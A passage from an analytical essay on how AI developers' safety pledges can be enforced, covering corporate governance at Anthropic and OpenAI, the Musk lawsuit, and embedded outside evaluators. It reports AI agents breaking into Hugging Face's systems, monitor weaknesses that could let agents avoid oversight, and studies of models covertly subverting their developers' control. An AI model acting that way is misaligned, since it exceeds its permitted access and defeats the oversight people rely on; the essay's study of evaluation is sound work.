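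That uncertainty matters for V. Suppose the developer, with no customer involved, agrees that V must approve every major release. This agreement is more like Moelis's than the hospital group's. Section 122(18) would cover it if V were a stockholder. But a verifier with shares could profit from the launch it was judging, and under the usual norms of evaluator independence it should hold no equity.

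Under the statute, the party whose consent the company needs does not have to be the stockholder who signs the contract. A foundation with a few shares could therefore sign a contract that names V as the approver. Alternatively, the company could issue V a share that carries a vote but no right to profits. Neither arrangement would remove any other financial ties V has to the developer.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

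Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit and whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. This status legally protects directors who delay a profitable launch for the public's sake. An ordinary board can also delay a launch, but would normally justify the decision by the company's long-term value.

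The balancing duty does not require the delay. Delaware's statute protects a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. In June, a board that had read the test results and thought the benefits of an early launch outweighed the dangers would probably be protected. The duty resembles draft (b), in which the developer promises only to make a judgment.

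Customers, employees and people whom a model endangers cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only stockholders can, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports an offer price of $83, at which about 24,000 Anthropic shares would be enough. A donor-funded safety organisation could afford that many, though it would still have to prove an extreme failure of judgment. A company can also stop being a PBC, which since 2020 has required only an ordinary charter amendment in Delaware.

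### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because it thought directors who answered only to investors might not strike the balance properly. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It holds one share of Class T stock, which carries no right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust's appointees first formed a majority on 14 April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

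Anthropic changed its voting structure for its Nasdaq listing in November 2026. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, however many shares they buy.

The trust nominally elects four of the seven directors, but it can choose only three on its own, one short of a majority. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can neither appoint nor remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. *Anthropic's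 corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the charter before the listing and lists four trust-elected directors without mentioning a consent condition.

Suppose Anthropic had kept the sample pledge as a policy and its executives wanted to launch in June without safeguards S. The trust could not veto the launch or dismiss the chief executive. If it learned of the plan in time, it could replace directors who supported the launch with people it expected to object. The new directors would owe the same balancing duty as the old ones and might decide the launch was justified. The trust therefore has more influence over the board's general character than over a decision due in two weeks.

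Whether the trust can survive a serious conflict with stockholders depends on its amendment rules. The trust's lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. They called this a failsafe against the trustees. They also wrote, in a passage that *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes, that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October 2026, according to loops, who found that the charter itself allowed no conversion of the Class T share without the trust's consent.

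The listing also gave employees Class E shares, largely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This is better than leaving the override to investors alone, since some employees joined because of Anthropic's safety commitments. But the founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, and employees who own shares may, like investors, gain from a launch.

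A failsafe is reasonable because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue aims that nobody else shares. In a comparison of the two companies' structures, which Fortune (2026) covered before the listing, Fried considered Anthropic's the better model and identified the investors' power to terminate the arrangement as the main difference. That power makes the structure easier for investors to accept but weakens it as a commitment, because investors are among those it is meant to restrain. An override that required a court or an unconnected charity to agree that the trustees had failed would still protect against bad trustees, but would reduce their independence less.

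### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The terms appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025), who had to decide whether to object to its restructuring. The Foundation owned about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group after the restructuring, but it controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its charter, sell itself, or give any other shares a vote in electing directors.

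Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's earlier restructuring plans, had objected that a PBC's directors would not by default put the mission first. The memorandum partly answers this. OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". In Raz's terms, the rule excludes a reason, so the directors in June could not consider the revenue the company would lose to a rival, though they could ask whether the rival's model made the world safer or less safe. Because the rule is in the charter, where section 141(a) allows limits on directors' judgment, it is more legally secure than a policy or a private agreement. It will still be hard to prove that a director who voted to launch was secretly considering revenue.

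The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require protective measures and halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group agreed by contract to give the committee an effective right of approval. Section 122(18) appears to permit that contract because the Foundation is a stockholder. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over an individual launch.

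But although the committee may halt a release, the memorandum does not oblige it to do so when safeguards S are missing. The committee is also part of the Foundation's board, which overlaps with the company board it supervises. The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, and the memorandum requires only one other Foundation director to stay off the company's board. The remaining Foundation directors may serve on both boards, so they may have approved the commercial plans that a halt would disrupt. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business but have less direct power.

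The Foundation can also give up its control. Its board decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares, and the committee's authority rests on a resolution that the same board passed in September 2024. The board must notify the attorney general before making material changes to that authority, so it cannot revoke it in secret. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made a public offering difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company try to modify the 2025 agreement.

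### Musk's case over OpenAI's founding promises

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission went to a three-week trial in a federal court in California in spring 2026. He had donated $38 million to the nonprofit. He wanted the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported.

By then the dispute was no longer about whether the founders had made a contract. The jury considered two claims against OpenAI and its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). A third claim was that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. A charitable-trust claim suited Musk because the recipient of a gift may have to use it for its stated purpose even if there was no bargain.

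On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. The time limits were three years for the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*. Musk sued in 2024, but the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

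The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed this when he told the Daily Journal that he would appeal. The verdict doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises to its donors, or that a court would hold a developer to its mission.

The pension fund in the Moelis case also lost because it sued too late, although Moelis's approval rights had been in place since the bank went public. A stockholder or donor who wants to hold a developer to its charter should sue soon after it first departs from the charter, even if the departure seems small and the developer promises that the mission is safe. Suing early is harder when the evidence is test results that only insiders can see.

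## Outside verifiers and the terms on which they work

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let embedded evaluators (OpenAI calls them embedded assessors) work on their premises and see some of this evidence. The agreements show how much a developer will concede to a verifier like V, whose certificate the developer needs under draft (c).

### What a verifier needs

A commitment is verifiable if an outsider can find out whether the developer has kept it and can tell the people who rely on it. To do this for the hospital group, V needs:

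1. A test with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether safeguards S block at least 95 of 100 specified attacks.
2. Access to the evidence, including the model, the test records and the people who ran the tests.
3. Independence, so that V's income and future work do not depend on what it finds.
4. Freedom to report, because a verifier that can tell only the developer about a breach leaves the hospital group no better informed.

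Some important claims have no simple test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models have attempted "subversion" during internal use, meaning covert work against the company's control over them. Apollo could confirm subversion by finding one logged attempt, but it can't rule subversion out, because an attempt may look innocent or leave no record. If it finds nothing, it can report only where it looked, which shows little when OpenAI lets it look in only a few places.

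Even when V finds a breach, the hospital group may be unable to prove it. Economists who study contracts distinguish between what the parties can observe and what they could prove in court. Suppose an engineer privately tells V that the developer ran the safeguard test six times and kept only the best result. V has good reason to refuse the certificate. But the engineer may later deny the conversation, the records are on the developer's computers, and V may have signed an agreement not to repeat what it hears. If the group sued, a court could order the developer to hand over the records, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally prevent that. But the group would first need to know enough to bring a credible claim.

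Draft (c) reduces this difficulty because a judge only has to check whether V signed before the launch. The group then depends heavily on V's honesty, and V may be less honest if the developer chooses and pays it.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering 473 plants.

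The researchers moved about half of the plants, selected at random, to a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random instead of letting the plants choose. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent technicians returned to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system, but the researchers checked readings there too so that they could compare the two systems.

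Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates such as soot, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

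Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Accurate reports mattered to the plants because the regulator could punish, or even close, a plant that exceeded the limit.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI. It changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checks helped most. A technician can repeat a particulate reading with standard equipment and compare it with a legal limit, but a second team re-checking Apollo's work would need the same access to OpenAI's systems and might reasonably interpret the same evidence differently. Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, but few organisations can do this kind of assessment, and they specialise in different problems.

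AI evaluators are also unlikely to falsify results as often as Gujarat's auditors did. Several are nonprofits whose influence depends on their reputation for honesty. Evaluators are more likely to accept a narrow question or soften a conclusion to be invited back than to falsify results. Still, the experiment gives a strong reason to ask who selects and pays an evaluator before relying on its reports.

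### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to the Straits Times article *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

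Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models develop in training and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the exact details were "still being worked out". Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it a commercial interest in the technology's success.

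Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund in Gujarat, especially if the fund, rather than the developer, chose the evaluator.

The agreement with METR gives the evaluator more independence. METR planned to use its own money and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it, since people in the same professional circles may be reluctant to embarrass each other.

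Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it has a redaction right, a developer's contractual right to have material removed from a verifier's report before publication. This right covers only narrowly defined categories of information, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

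METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR has accepted binding confidentiality terms and separated the embedded team from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on risk.

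Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic selected METR and negotiated what METR may publish, whereas a bank does neither with its examiners. The terms Anthropic accepted do, however, restrict what it can suppress.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, began in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons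 chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessments in September. They included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described the agreements as pilots (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*) and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord.

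Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine subversion by models during internal use, as well as whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, and whether the company could detect it from a model's reasoning. OpenAI agreed to supply relevant code, data and training results, and to let Apollo query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI limited this access to particular claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

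METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards it receives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reprints terms under which METR would set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, pointed out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI also made a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems separately.

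Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms of the four. Transluce's staff can see the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's safety documentation. They will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

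Goodfire's role is closer to consulting: it will examine the internal workings of models during training to help OpenAI find and correct problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it does less to help outsiders judge whether OpenAI has kept a promise.

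The terms that the companies and evaluators have described compare as follows:

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR can report on risks, incidents and company practices; SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report | Apollo assesses agreed claims; METR sets priorities within one training run; Transluce reviews selected internal tests |
| Access | METR sees roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except for three categories of information | OpenAI decides what each assessor needs and can refuse requests for more |
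| Staff | Anthropic chooses the organisations | OpenAI chooses the organisations and must approve Transluce's team members |
| Payment | Anthropic funds Accenture; METR planned to use its own money | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information from METR's reports; METR can object publicly | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
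| Employee interviews | Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR | Apollo and Transluce can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Escalation | METR can take disputes over redactions to the public | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Publication | METR can publish without approval; evaluators in the lowest tier cannot | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

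### Decisions that remain with OpenAI

Contract law distinguishes between what OpenAI has promised and what it has left to its own discretion. OpenAI has promised Transluce six weeks of access to certain models and records, and it would break that promise by locking the team out in the second week. It has not promised any further access. Transluce can request more, but "OpenAI decides whether we get it." If OpenAI had offered only this discretionary access, its offer would resemble draft (a), in which the developer reserves the right to change its mind at any time.

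OpenAI gave up more discretion in its agreement with Apollo. It may withhold information on the grounds that sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable to the company. The same limit applies to its redaction requests. This works much like draft (b), under which the developer must honestly judge its safeguards adequate. OpenAI still makes the decision, but the agreement rules out one reason for it. Apollo may struggle to prove that OpenAI acted for that reason, because damaging evidence about a model will often contain trade secrets too.

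Transluce's publication terms create a larger gap for the sample pledge. OpenAI can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models. Suppose that in June the developer has built a model above level X and wants to launch it in two weeks without safeguards S. The model is still internal, so an evaluator under these terms could not warn the hospital group about it, even if it already had the test results. It could report on the model publicly only after the launch, which the pledge was supposed to prevent.

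Although the restriction keeps the findings from the public, Transluce will give them in full to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. If Transluce can't settle a dispute with the company, it can also raise concerns directly with the committee. The hospital group, however, has no right to know what the committee has read.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo may suggest others. If an employee OpenAI has not chosen approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report that a manager is hiding bad test results may therefore stay silent.

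Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it also recreates the problem of the engineer at lunch, who gives V good reason to believe something that V cannot prove. As a partial solution, Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limits its conclusions.

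### Why it helps to report a refusal

Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse requests, but the right to publish this information lets readers take any refusals into account when they interpret the report.

Suppose readers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer's training records contain evidence of a serious problem. They expect a developer with such a problem to refuse access to the records 60 per cent of the time. A developer with no problem would refuse 20 per cent of the time, for ordinary reasons such as security. If the evaluator reports a refusal, readers should raise their estimate of a problem to

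(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43 per cent.

If the agreement allowed refusals only on narrow grounds, a developer with no problem might refuse 5 per cent of the time, and the same refusal would then raise the estimate to 75 per cent. If developers could refuse for any reason, and all of them refused equally often, readers would learn nothing from a refusal. A right to report refusals is therefore more useful when the developer has few innocent reasons to refuse.

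The right also protects readers from relying too heavily on a clean report. A finding of no subversion is stronger evidence if Apollo could search all of a model's training records than if it saw only a sample that OpenAI had selected. Apollo calls openness about such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

Evaluators have not always had this right. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had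 redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future, and the November terms for Apollo and Transluce provided more.

### How the agreements measure up

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, had published an open letter on 18 September, before most of the agreements. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to:

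- use evaluators that are meaningfully independent and have full editorial control
- embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree
- allow public release of findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including loss of funding, for unwelcome findings
- give evaluators access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees

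METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to these conditions. METR has broad access and funding that Anthropic does not control, and Anthropic has no veto. But the Forum's letter would exempt only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties from employee-level access, so Anthropic's restrictions on model architecture and legally privileged material go further than the letter allows.

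Anthropic's deal with Accenture is harder to assess. The Forum opposes payment that depends on an evaluator's findings but does not prohibit developers from paying for evaluations. It also says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. An evaluator could satisfy both rules and still worry about losing its next contract, as many of Gujarat's auditors presumably did. The letter's payment terms are weaker than those of the system that worked in Gujarat.

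OpenAI meets the condition on using several organisations, but the rights it gave them fall short of the other conditions. The Forum accepts redactions that protect certain critical interests, such as security and individual privacy, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. The Forum also wants verifiers to have candid, one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, but OpenAI has to approve the people Apollo and Transluce speak to.

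These terms are also hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the internal Slack channels where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI deserved credit for voluntarily bringing in credible organisations, but that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment.

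OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said that the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for testing its safety claims. The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot, since nobody knows in advance which access an assessment will need, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more than his company was ready to give. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

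This excuse is also weaker than it used to be. The Forum had already published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. Anthropic had agreed to give METR much broader access a month before OpenAI announced its pilots. That agreement shows that a leading developer considered such access workable, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have copied it safely.

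The companies' worries about trade secrets are more substantial. Evaluators may work for several developers, and details of how a company trains its models could be very valuable to its rivals. Some information could also help criminals get around safeguards. In the October article that CNA carried, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks.

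However, an evaluator may most need the information that a company most wants to protect. To find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, Apollo has to see how the training worked, which competitors would also like to know. A rule that excluded all valuable trade secrets would exclude much of the evidence. METR's agreement addresses the risk of leaks by isolating the embedded team within METR and binding it to confidentiality, so that the team can study evidence that the public cannot see. OpenAI's requirement that Apollo work on company equipment serves a similar purpose.

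Giving the developer time to repair a flaw before publication is easier to justify, because immediately publishing a way to defeat its safeguards could help an attacker. But the delay should have a fixed limit, or the developer could postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely by claiming that repairs were still under way.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees' willingness to speak to evaluators became an issue at OpenAI shortly before it announced the pilots. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

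Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported their warning that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

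OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" the three had published, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was still committed to outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company said the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation.

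The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, or how, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers say they don't know the specific allegations. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed METR as an assessor the following month, which counts against the strongest version of that fear, but the assignment was narrower than METR had wanted.

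Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them may be more cautious with an embedded evaluator. An engineer cannot easily tell whether answering METR's question is part of the job or breaches company policy. Written permission to discuss specified subjects would help, as would a rule against firing employees for answering an evaluator in good faith. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation only for evaluators, although evaluators depend on employees who have more to lose.

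### The first results and the dispute with Apollo

The findings published by early December came mainly from work evaluators did before the autumn agreements. In the review that ended in August, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. Embedded access had allowed just two visiting researchers to find problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed or not yet corrected.

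Earlier in the year, several companies had given METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's later agreement with Anthropic gave the company less control over publication.

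The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that permission to see records is not enough if evaluators have too little time to read them. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was sometimes wrong or overconfident. An evaluation agreement should therefore specify how many evaluators will work and for how long, as well as which files they can see. METR's six people at Anthropic and Apollo's six at OpenAI are an improvement, though each company produces more evidence than six people can read.

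OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing their agreement less than three weeks after announcing it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to and had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

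OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while discussions were still open. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

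Both could be describing the same access. Access to a single training run, however large, may be enough to test whether that run rewarded subversion, but it could leave out most of a model's internal use, which Apollo had also agreed to assess. The dispute seems to have arisen because the agreement specified Apollo's questions more clearly than the evidence OpenAI had to supply. A schedule listing the models, dates and types of record would have made a breach much easier to identify. Without one, the right to report a refusal is less useful, because OpenAI can say that it is still discussing access and has not refused anything.

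Apollo's ability to complain in public still had some value, because its complaint alerted readers to the assessment's limits months before they might otherwise have seen a final report, and pressed OpenAI to explain itself. The November agreements led to a dispute about access before they produced any findings. Transluce's assessment was due to start in early December, and Apollo's report had no announced publication date.

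### Whether a bad finding can stop a launch

None of the terms the companies and evaluators have described lets an evaluator halt training or block a deployment. If METR concluded that a Claude model was dangerous, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic would decide whether to release the model. The Forum's minimum conditions cover what evaluators may see and report, but do not require a company to act on their findings.

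Giving evaluators a veto carries risks. Their methods are new, and a mistaken finding could keep a useful model or a better safeguard from the public. A veto would also give the developer, its investors and its rivals much more reason to pressure an evaluator. A more limited power might let the evaluator delay a launch for 30 days while someone else reviews a serious finding. Even that would have constrained the developer in June, when a rival was due to launch in two weeks, because the developer couldn't have avoided the delay by promising to read the report carefully.

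OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete report and could act on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable power over a launch. Apart from action by the committee, a developer mainly risks its reputation. In the earlier formula, the evaluators increase *p*, the chance of detection, but the agreements do little to increase *L*, the developer's loss.

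The hospital group could try to add a consequence by naming one of these evaluators as V in draft (c). Because METR is free to publish at Anthropic, it might be able to tell the group whether the required safeguards were in place, if it was willing to issue certificates and could do so without revealing protected information. Transluce could not do this under its present terms with OpenAI, because the model would still be internal when the group needed the answer. OpenAI would first have to let Transluce disclose at least whether the model had passed.

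## Counterparties, remedies and money at stake

Even a reliable report that the developer launched without V's certificate helps the hospital group only if somebody can act on it. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can abandon voluntary commitments whenever they want, with few immediate repercussions. A contract improves on this if its holder wants to enforce it and the remedy costs the developer more than it gained from the breach.

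### Who could hold the pledge

The developer could make the promise in draft (c) to several kinds of counterparty, each with its own reasons to enforce it or sell the developer a release.

| Counterparty | What it could give in exchange | Why it might enforce | What might persuade it to waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Fees or a long-term order | A bad launch could disrupt its work | A discount or early access |
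| Lender | A lower interest rate | An accident could prevent repayment | A fee or a higher rate |
| Insurer | Cover at a lower premium | It pays for accidents | A higher premium |
| Investor | Capital | An accident could wipe out its shares | The profits from an early launch |
| Non-profit | Testing of the developer's models | Safety is its purpose | Donations or continued access |
| Rival | A matching promise | An early launch could take its customers | A release from its own promise |

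Lenders and insurers assess and take on risk as a business, so a developer in a hurry may be able to pay them to accept more of it. A non-profit is less likely to accept money to release the developer from its promise, unless it depends on the developer for funding or access. The non-profit has to give something of value in return for the promise, but work such as testing models would be enough. A rival has a strong motive to enforce the promise, though it might care more about slowing a competitor than about safety.

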